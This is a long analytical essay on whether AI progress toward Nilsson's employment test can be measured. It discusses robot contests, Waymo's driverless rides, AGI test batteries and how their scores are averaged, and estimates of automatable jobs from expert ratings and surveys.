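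The Robotics Challenge followed the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where radiation kept people away from work they could otherwise have done by hand. Robots had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task. Several fell over. Human operators guided them over a connection that DARPA deliberately disrupted, so the scores measured people and robots working together. The scores are little evidence of what the robots could have done unaided, which is what Nilsson's test would count.

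The driving challenges led most clearly to a commercial product. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 with engineers from the winning teams, and the project later became the company Waymo. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Muehlhauser wrote that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a car like Google's as a sign that general intelligence had arrived, but that Google had used "cheats", such as mapping roads in great detail in advance. Critics of contests complain about just this kind of clever engineering. It hardly matters to passengers, but it makes a successful ride weaker evidence of how the car would manage on an unmapped road.

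By September 2026 Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The most detailed figures, from California's regulator, show 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50 per cent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

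Whether a machine can now do a taxi driver's job depends on the acceptability threshold. Waymo's cars stopped for help from its remote staff 161,824 times in California between July and September, or about 4 times per 100 rides, so they fail if the job must be done entirely unaided. If each stop took a helper five minutes, the stops would add up to about 147 hours of work a day, or 18 eight-hour shifts, for a service that provided about 44,000 rides a day. Waymo would need more helpers than that to cover busy periods, but far fewer than the number of drivers it would otherwise need. A threshold that required entirely unaided work would miss nearly all of this saving in labor.

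Other figures in Hubbard's article complicate the comparison with human drivers. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and then restored access gradually. A taxi firm would be unhappy with a human driver who had that restriction. Almost 48 per cent of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard, which raises the cost of each ride. Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6 per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. That was the lowest rate in seven quarters, but comparing it with the rate for human drivers would require figures that also count minor contact.

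This point came 21 years after Stanley's win. In that time, the hard part changed from finishing a course at all to handling rare situations well enough for the public to ride.

### The coffee test

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues later turned the prediction into a test. In the version MIRI quotes, the robot must enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, and find the coffee.

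The coffee test is pass or fail, and it doesn't specify how many houses the robot must visit, how long it may take, or whether it passes if it makes the coffee but breaks a mug. One successful video would therefore prove little. A better test would measure how often the robot made drinkable coffee, without help or damage, in, say, 100 houses its builders had never seen. It could also give partial credit for getting as far as the right cupboard.

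Even a perfect score would not show that the robot was useful for other housework, because its builders might have trained it on thousands of coffee machines. Muehlhauser's remark about driverless cars applies here too, since a company could photograph and map a house before the robot started work. That would be sensible for a commercial household robot, but it would defeat the purpose of the test, which requires an unfamiliar house.

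In a post about Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid, the Foresight Institute mentioned a 1930 advertisement for a robot maid and predicted that robots would be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that. The first half of the prediction was roughly right. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested robots in homes where they had not trained. The robots could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, though they did not always succeed. This was progress toward the coffee test, where the central difficulty is coping with an unfamiliar room.

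Contests for household robots have existed for years, including RoboCup@Home, where an outside jury scores the finals partly on how useful a demonstration would be in everyday life. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) argue that such contests still rely on structured scenes because every team must face the same task. They instead followed three robots over three years in increasingly realistic settings. One cleaned a park, another cleaned a pedestrian underpass, and the third helped visitors in a public library.

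These robots were at levels 6 and 7 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning roughly that prototypes worked in realistic conditions but were not yet finished products. A panel of specialists judged whether the robots did the task, how they interacted with people, and whether they were safe and made economic sense. The panel found it could not use one fixed set of measurements for all three. As the settings became more realistic, new difficulties appeared that the common measurements only partly captured.

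Safety is a particular problem outside factories. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that most of the tests they could borrow came from industry and were designed for healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. Parks and libraries also have children and frail people, who may not understand what a robot is about to do or be able to get out of its way. Homes do too, so it is harder to prove that a household robot is safe than to show that it can make coffee.

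### The physical jobs on Nilsson's list

Eight of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly manual, and the contests suggest that machines will learn some of them faster than others. An employer can often prepare a workplace for a machine, much as Google mapped the roads. A warehouse can put its goods in standard boxes for a robot packer, a factory can bring each part to a robot assembler in the same position, and a restaurant can buy plates that a robot dishwasher can grip easily. Hotel rooms are harder to prepare for a robot cleaner because guests leave their belongings everywhere. Roofers' helpers and home health aides work in a different place for each customer.

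Robot soccer provides little evidence about whether robots could do most of these jobs. It shows that humanoids can walk quickly, get up after a fall and coordinate with one another, but they play with their feet, and a small engine repairer needs hands that can loosen a rusted bolt without snapping it. Turning the valve and opening the door in DARPA's disaster contest were closer to this work, and robots had difficulty with both tasks even when people guided them.

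Planning is probably no longer the main obstacle. A language model can list the steps for cleaning a hotel room or changing a spark plug, and the results on formal problems suggest that it can keep long sequences in order. A robot still has to carry out each step with its hands, and the physical skills that people hardly notice can be the hardest to build.

Mistakes also matter more in some of these jobs than in others. A soccer robot that falls over can get up, and a packer that drops a box of towels does little harm. An aide that drops a patient may kill them, so this is one of the jobs that need a separate limit on serious errors. Memmesheimer and colleagues likewise recommend that safety be a mandatory part of any evaluation of robots in public places.

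Care aides are also one of the largest occupations in America. If jobs are weighted by number of workers, the lack of a machine that could be trusted to lift a patient would hold the score down even after robots had taken over several of the other manual jobs.

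## Can a battery of tests stand in for the whole range of human work?

Nobody can try a machine in all of the 1,500 or so jobs in Nilsson's source, so testers have to choose a smaller set and hope that it represents the rest. One way is to draw jobs at random, as pollsters draw voters. If a machine could do half of the jobs, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about ten percentage points of the truth. A sample of 22, the number Nilsson printed, could be 20 points out. But each of the hundred trials would need a workplace, weeks of work and judges who know the trade.

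Most people who designed batteries made the task easier by testing the abilities that different jobs have in common. A dispatcher, a paralegal and a home health aide all have to follow instructions, remember what happened yesterday and notice when something looks wrong. If a few dozen tests covered every such ability, a machine that passed them all might be able to learn any of the jobs. This approach works fairly well with people, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, but it is much less clear that it works with machines.

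### From preschool to a stranger's kitchen

Adams and colleagues wanted milestones between a newborn's abilities and an adult's, so they drew a map of human development with two axes. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of development, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children gain from speech, teachers and tools such as books. The far corner of the map, where both kinds of development are complete, is labeled with Nilsson's name. They placed scenarios between the corners, and each scenario combines tasks with a setting.

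| Scenario | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including some its builders have never seen, from the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk and play ball, either as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through the grade school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and pass the children's assessments |
| Stories and scenes | Watch a film and retell it in words, or turn a written story into a film sequence |
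| School | Join a real high school class through a screen, learn from the textbook and deal with classmates |
| Coffee test | Make and serve coffee in an unfamiliar house |

Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of human competence, including memory, planning, motivation and social interaction, to check that the scenarios covered enough of the range. The tasks for each scenario were supposed to cover all 14. In the preschool scenario, for example, Ben moves a ball from a red box to a blue one while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the coffee test, the robot has to work out that it can use a drip pot without its top but not a percolator, and to respond suitably if the householder doesn't want the robot there. Adams and colleagues admitted that they drew up the list by intuition, because cognitive science could not supply a complete one.

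They suggested, as a rough guide, that a system that did well on tasks from a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. Doing well in half the areas would show very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent the system's builders could say they were almost there.

Engineers could handle a long list of tasks by writing a separate program for each one, plus a simple program that picks between them. Adams and colleagues called this shortcut the "big switch statement", and Nilsson's fraction is open to it too. They suggested drawing the test setting from a broad class, so that a system might face any preschool rather than one its builders know in advance. Many of their tasks also require learning, so even a program written for a single task would have to learn.

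Some of the scenarios allow the machine a good deal of help. In the school scenario, hidden staff could handle speech recognition if necessary, so that researchers could study how the machine learns without first solving every problem of perception. That makes sense for research, but the result would not show that the machine could succeed unaided.

Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and earns a degree. A degree is a battery of tests that universities already run, with dozens of courses, many examiners and new questions every year. Because it takes years, it also tests whether a machine can build on what it learned earlier. However, a machine that already knew the textbooks could pass many of the exams without learning anything in class. Degrees also leave out many kinds of work, since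 hardly any require students to clean hotel rooms or lift patients.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known recent battery. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores on them rise and fall together. Almost all the major individual intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree.

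The battery tests ten broad abilities, each worth ten points out of 100. Many of the tasks are ordinary, as the examples in the table show.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
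| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
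| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give sample questions, but they let graders choose the best tests available at the time. A company therefore can't raise its score just by training a model on published answers. But two graders may give the same model different scores, and most subtests are worth only one to four points, so a single disagreement can noticeably change the total.

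They also say that they are not measuring the range of human work. The battery leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. A machine with no body could score 100 and still be unable to do the eight mainly manual jobs on Nilsson's list. It also might not know how to be a paralegal and, like an educated adult on the first day of a job, would have to learn. The battery comes closer to measuring whether a machine is the kind of educable system Nilsson wanted than to measuring the fraction of jobs it can do.

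### How an average hides a zero

GPT-5 scored 57 overall but zero for storing new memories, so a courier firm using it would have to give it a customer's new gate code again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with the same "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

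$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, as a percentage, and $n$ is the number of abilities. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more than they do the geometric mean. The table applies all three to four profiles, two of them invented.

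| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 on all ten abilities | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 on nine abilities, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 |

The ordinary average does not distinguish between the first two machines. The last two rows show the opposite problem, that the geometric mean can be too sensitive. A modest improvement in one ability raises it from zero to 54, while the ordinary average rises by three points.

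A single zero makes a geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number and reports a mean of 16. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. With the scores above, one millionth of full marks gives about 15, and one thousandth gives 31. Fourati's preferred measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4, but the choice of number affects those figures too. (Fourati used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.) The criticism of the ordinary average is sound, but 24 is no more natural a measure of GPT-5's generality than 57.

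None of these averages measures the share of jobs a machine could do. To do a job, a machine must be good enough at every ability the job requires, but it doesn't need any others. Someone who proofreads unrelated documents can forget each one after finishing it, but a receptionist needs to remember guests from one day to the next. If most jobs require workers to remember what they learn, a machine with GPT-5's profile might be able to do very few of them, whatever its average.

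The zero may be a poor measure of usefulness, because engineers often get round weak memory by having a model write notes and read them back, or by putting a huge amount of text in front of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create a brittle illusion of generality, and argue that they are expensive and break down over days or weeks of work. An employer would notice such a breakdown. But if a machine using these workarounds did the job acceptably, Nilsson's test would count it, because a capability definition disregards how a system works inside.

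### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the battery still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released many stronger models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected one of these, GPT-5.4, to beat GPT-5's score of 57, especially on memory if software around the model helped it. He doubted that it would reach 100. He also doubted that 100 would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

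Other measures suggest that the score would have risen. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. That 12-point gain does not convert into points on the ten-ability battery, and a model could achieve it through better mathematics and programming without any improvement in memory.

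In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the battery's co-authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. The article argues that ordinary engineering should close most of the gaps, such as those in vision and hearing, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

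There were no newer scores to check the claim against when Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, but he argued from ten requirements he had set out for a bet. A battery can settle such a dispute only if someone runs it on the new model and both sides have agreed beforehand to accept the result.

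Google DeepMind has begun a rival battery that would depend less on graders' judgement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten faculties, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Machines and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people a machine outperforms in each faculty.

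Such a profile would be easy to interpret one faculty at a time, but requiring an above-median score on all ten can be an odd standard. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share must be larger, but many employable people would still fall short.

Burnell and colleagues have drawn profiles only of hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public contest to build the missing tests.

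### Tests made for people, taken by machines

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that human tests are a poor guide to what machines can do. He grants that educators and psychologists have developed these tests with great care. But the tests are meant to tell people apart, so they leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering one's own name.

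When a person does well on an exam, we can infer that they also have everyday knowledge the exam doesn't test, but we can't infer this about a machine. A student who can answer a New York science exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts surely also knows whether you can fold a watermelon. Davis pointed out that a program might answer the first question and fail the second. He also noted that exams never reward a candidate for writing "I don't know", though this is often the right answer at work.

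Machines can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs that researchers used to test whether programs understood logic. A program had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did well, but other researchers later found that the programs could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the workers who wrote the contradictions had usually just added a "not".

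His last worry is that the machine will make rare but bizarre mistakes. A test of a few hundred questions may never trigger one, so the first may appear when the machine is driving a car or advising a patient. Employers don't usually have to worry that a competent accountant will suddenly write nonsense.

Many of Davis's examples come from around 2020 and no longer hold. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave even GPT-4 full marks for common sense. The general argument has held up much better. By 2025, as Khoja and Hiscott note, the best language models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet GPT-5 scored zero for remembering things from one day to the next. No one would need to test a human medalist for that kind of memory. Khoja and Hiscott also report that top models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual intelligence test when someone described the pictures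 in words, so low scores on that test reflected poor visual perception more than poor reasoning.

The same results also support the case for a battery, since a battery based on human tests revealed the score of zero. Davis's objection is very strong against giving a machine the bar exam and concluding that it can practise law, but weaker against a battery that deliberately includes the things people take for granted. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones, which would catch some of the programs that pass by a trick.

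Khoja and Hiscott offer another argument for batteries. They think forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often talking about different things, and that a shared score would let them compare predictions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival definitions, rates the ten-ability battery highly for breadth because psychologists fixed the list beforehand, so nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a favoured model lacks it. But the study also says the battery doesn't require a machine to cope with new conditions in any of the areas it covers.

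There is also some evidence that machines' abilities are correlated, as people's are. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities of AI systems rose with the amount of computation used to train them. This correlation makes a battery a reasonable way to rank models. But a battery can stand in for 1,500 jobs only if a model at human level on the tested abilities can be assumed to have reached it on the untested ones, and the correlation doesn't justify that assumption.

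Davis also points out that a technology can make a job unnecessary by changing how everyone else works. Any test of human skills, including Nilsson's, can miss this. A typing test, for example, would have revealed nothing about word processors, which displaced typists without being able to feed paper or change a ribbon. Davis recommends looking for strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score, and thinks the most reliable tests measure a well-defined task in a particular workplace. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that their profiles can't replace trials on the work a system will do.

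### One open-ended test instead of many

Two well-known figures in the industry have proposed replacing the battery with one demanding task. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving a machine $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman wanted to know what a machine could accomplish in the world rather than whether it was intelligent.

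The test has a simple success condition, and a machine can't earn the money by excelling at one step and failing at the rest. But it is much less useful as a measure of human work. Very few human shopkeepers multiply their money by ten in a few months, so failure would prove little. Success might be luck. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of finding a fashionable product, a company that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success to report. And a machine that made the million would have shown only that it could do one job, running an online shop.

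Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge chooses and designs several days of remote work for a machine or a skilled professional. Either candidate gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

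Ng objects to fixed sets of questions because developers tune their models to them, even if only indirectly. In his test, nobody knows in advance what the judge will choose. The test also includes training, so a machine that forgot what it was taught the day before would probably fail, whereas a conventional exam might not reveal the problem. Of these proposals, his comes closest to testing Nilsson's educable system.

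A single judge's choice is still only one job, and a lenient judge might pick something the machine already does well. Repeating the test with jobs drawn at random from an official list would fix this. A hundred such trials would estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the fraction of remote jobs a machine can learn. This wouldn't require a theory of which abilities matter, but it also wouldn't cover jobs that can't be done through a screen, such as cleaning or helping roofers.

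## Can the fraction be estimated from expert ratings or employment figures?

A hundred workplace trials would be expensive, so most estimates of how much work machines can do come from asking experts which jobs or tasks a machine could do, or from looking for the effects of machines in employment statistics. Either method can cover the whole economy without testing a machine in any job. The best-known result, that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk of automation, is easy to mistake for a value of Nilsson's fraction.

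### Where the 47 per cent came from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. They took 702 occupations from the O*NET database and, with machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, labelled 70 of them by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They picked occupations they felt sure about, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

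Five of the 70 are also among Nilsson's 22 examples. Paralegals and dishwashers got a 1, while marriage and family therapists, convention planners and housekeeping cleaners got a 0.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne relied on three kinds of ability that they thought engineers would struggle to automate: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and dealing with people. They used nine of O*NET's ratings of occupations, including originality, persuasion and how often the job involves cramped spaces. On O*NET's scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

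They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It combines an occupation's nine ratings, $x$, into a score $f(x)$, and turns the score into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a score of −2 gives 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and testing it on the other half, and they did this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the first a higher probability about 89 per cent of the time. The labels therefore followed a pattern that the nine ratings could capture, but they could still have been wrong, because the classifier had no evidence beyond the labels about what machines could do.

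Finally, they added up the workers and found that occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 accounted for 47 per cent of American employment in 2010, and those below 0.3 for 33 per cent. In terms of the formula for $F$, Frey and Osborne weighted jobs by number of workers and set $a_i$ to 1 whenever the probability reached 0.7. They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would automate. So the 47 per cent is a forecast of what machines would become able to do, extrapolated from opinions about 70 occupations.

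### Testing the forecast

In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found problems at nearly every step of Frey and Osborne's method. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1 by hand, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff and designing accounting systems. The labelling assumed that enough data was available, which ignored the work of collecting it, an important part of many skilled jobs labelled 1. Frey and Osborne considered dexterity an obstacle to automation, but their classifier gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that needed more of it. Coelli and Borland thought the hand labels were the likely cause.

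The headline figure also depends on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it with different cut-offs and with two simpler classifiers of their own. The table shows the percentage of workers that each version puts at high risk.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's classifier | Simple classifier | Simple classifier with curved relationships |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| 0.7 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
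| 0.9 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 | 30.5 | 46.5 |

A probability of 0.7 is, in effect, a guess at how likely the experts would have been to give the occupation a 1. It doesn't mean that a machine could do 70 per cent of the job, or that an employer would accept 70 per cent of the machine's work. Any cutoff above which we concluded that machines can do the job would be arbitrary.

Other researchers combined the same probabilities with workers' own reports of their tasks and concluded that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at risk. Those reports seem useful, since two people with the same job title may do different things. But Coelli and Borland attribute most of the gap between this estimate and the earlier one to coarse data, which lumped all occupations into 39 groups and so blurred the differences between them.

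Coelli and Borland also compared Frey and Osborne's forecast with what happened to employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0. Most of this difference disappeared once they took account of whether the work was routine, a distinction economists already used. Routine office and sales employment grew by about 1 per cent, while the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, nearly doubled in number.

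This was a fair test of whether the ratings help to predict employment, and they added very little. It was a much weaker test of the claim about capability, because it covered only five years of a predicted decade or two, and because employment could in principle have grown in every high-risk occupation while machines became able to do all the work.

Machines' progress since 2013 is better evidence, and it gives the forecast a mixed record. The experts gave taxi drivers a 1, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of American cities. But Frey and Osborne expected creativity to protect mathematicians for decades, and AI has since proved several famous conjectures, while robots still have trouble with unfamiliar kitchens. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, but the experts were clearly wrong about how long one of their main obstacles to automation would last,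 and the classifier applied that mistake to hundreds of occupations.

### Asking about tasks instead of jobs

Osborne later helped run a survey that avoided some of these problems. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 specialists how far existing technology could automate individual tasks. Each specialist saw five occupations with their five most important tasks, and rated each task from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). They then used a model to estimate ratings for 2,067 work activities from the 4,599 responses. The average was 2.65, slightly above the middle of the scale.

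We can learn little about whole jobs from that average. A rating of 3 meant that a machine could do most of the task but still needed a person, so a job made up entirely of 3s would add nothing to Nilsson's fraction. Air traffic controllers, for example, averaged 2.93. The model's estimates also fell within half a point of the experts' combined rating only 64.5 per cent of the time, modestly better than the 57.5 per cent achieved by guessing the average for every activity.

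Experts often disagree even when they have a detailed description of the task. In July 2022 the OECD asked 12 computer scientists to rate their confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI could do each of 13 practical tasks. The tasks came from exams that certify workers in six occupations. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that at least seven of the 12 agreed on nine tasks, answering yes for four and no for five. They split on the other four. One expert's average confidence across all 13 tasks was 30 per cent and another's was 73 per cent.

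The wording of the tasks probably affected the ratings too, as the experts tended to rate tasks with short descriptions higher. They had 35 per cent confidence in a briefly described manicure, but only 19 per cent in a chemical hair treatment with detailed instructions. The manicure may just be easier and safer. But one product design task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of an unspecified object, so the experts had to guess how hard it was. A second round, in which they rated the separate abilities each task required, confused them further.

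OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, which made the experts' ratings out of date before the OECD published them. The experts then said that ChatGPT could do some of the language and reasoning work they had considered moderately difficult.

The most influential ratings since then measure exposure. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it, without loss of quality. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks in O*NET. One of the resulting scores for an occupation is

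$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

Here $E_1$ is the share of tasks that a language model alone would speed up this much, and $E_2$ is the share that it would speed up this much only with extra software. Suppose a receptionist has 20 tasks, of which a language model alone would speed up four and a model with extra software would speed up another eight. Then $E_1$ is 0.2, $E_2$ is 0.4, and the receptionist's score is 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone would substantially speed up about 15 per cent of tasks across the American economy, and that extra software would raise this to between 47 and 56 per cent.

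This second 47 per cent is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's, and neither figure is the share of jobs that machines can do. If a paralegal could do every task in half the time with AI, the occupation would be fully exposed, but the firm would still need a paralegal. Lindenlaub and colleagues found that exposure is also a poor guide to which occupations actually use AI.

### Letting workers judge the output

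Raters do better when they can see the machine's output. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 at more than 70 per cent. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect a success rate of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

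These numbers come much closer to what Nilsson wanted, because the judges know the trade and apply a low but explicit standard, work of "minimally sufficient quality". But the numbers don't cover manual work, and they describe tasks, so they can't be read as a share of jobs. The latest measurement is also more than a year old.

The title refers to two ways in which machines might improve. In a crashing wave, they suddenly become good at a narrow set of tasks, and in a rising tide, they gradually improve at many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of crashing waves. A rising tide could still make Nilsson's fraction jump. If machines score 70 per cent on nearly every task, they may fall short of the threshold in nearly every job, and the fraction stays close to zero. As they approach reliability on all of these tasks, many desk jobs could cross the threshold within a few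 years of one another. Someone who watched only the fraction would get very little warning, which is a good reason to publish task ratings alongside it.

### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on whether a survey asks about tasks or jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares three surveys that asked when unaided machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and when they could do so in every occupation. The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

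| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2016, researchers thought machines would outperform people at all tasks in 45 years and in all jobs in 120 years. These answers are very hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, and a whole job can also be seen as one complicated task, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Both questions also set the same standard of quality and cost.

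One review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions. Some may have thought about adoption anyway, because it is hard to picture a job as fully automatable while millions of people still do it.

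Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about all jobs first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespersons and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

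A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some people were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked how likely this was within given periods, such as 20 years, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50 per cent in 34 years.

This gap is a problem for the employment test because Nilsson described the goal in terms of tasks but measured progress in terms of jobs. The same researchers' opinions could support a forecast that his fraction will reach 100 per cent either in the 2040s or in the next century.

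As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was the most recent large one to ask both questions. A smaller panel has since answered a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person, which corresponds to $k = 5$ in the cost condition for $F$. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming they do agree by then, was 2050.

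This date is close to the 2047 that researchers gave for all tasks, even though the definition mentions occupations. The definition also excludes physical work and allows a tenth of the tasks to remain undone, and those differences alone could make the date earlier.

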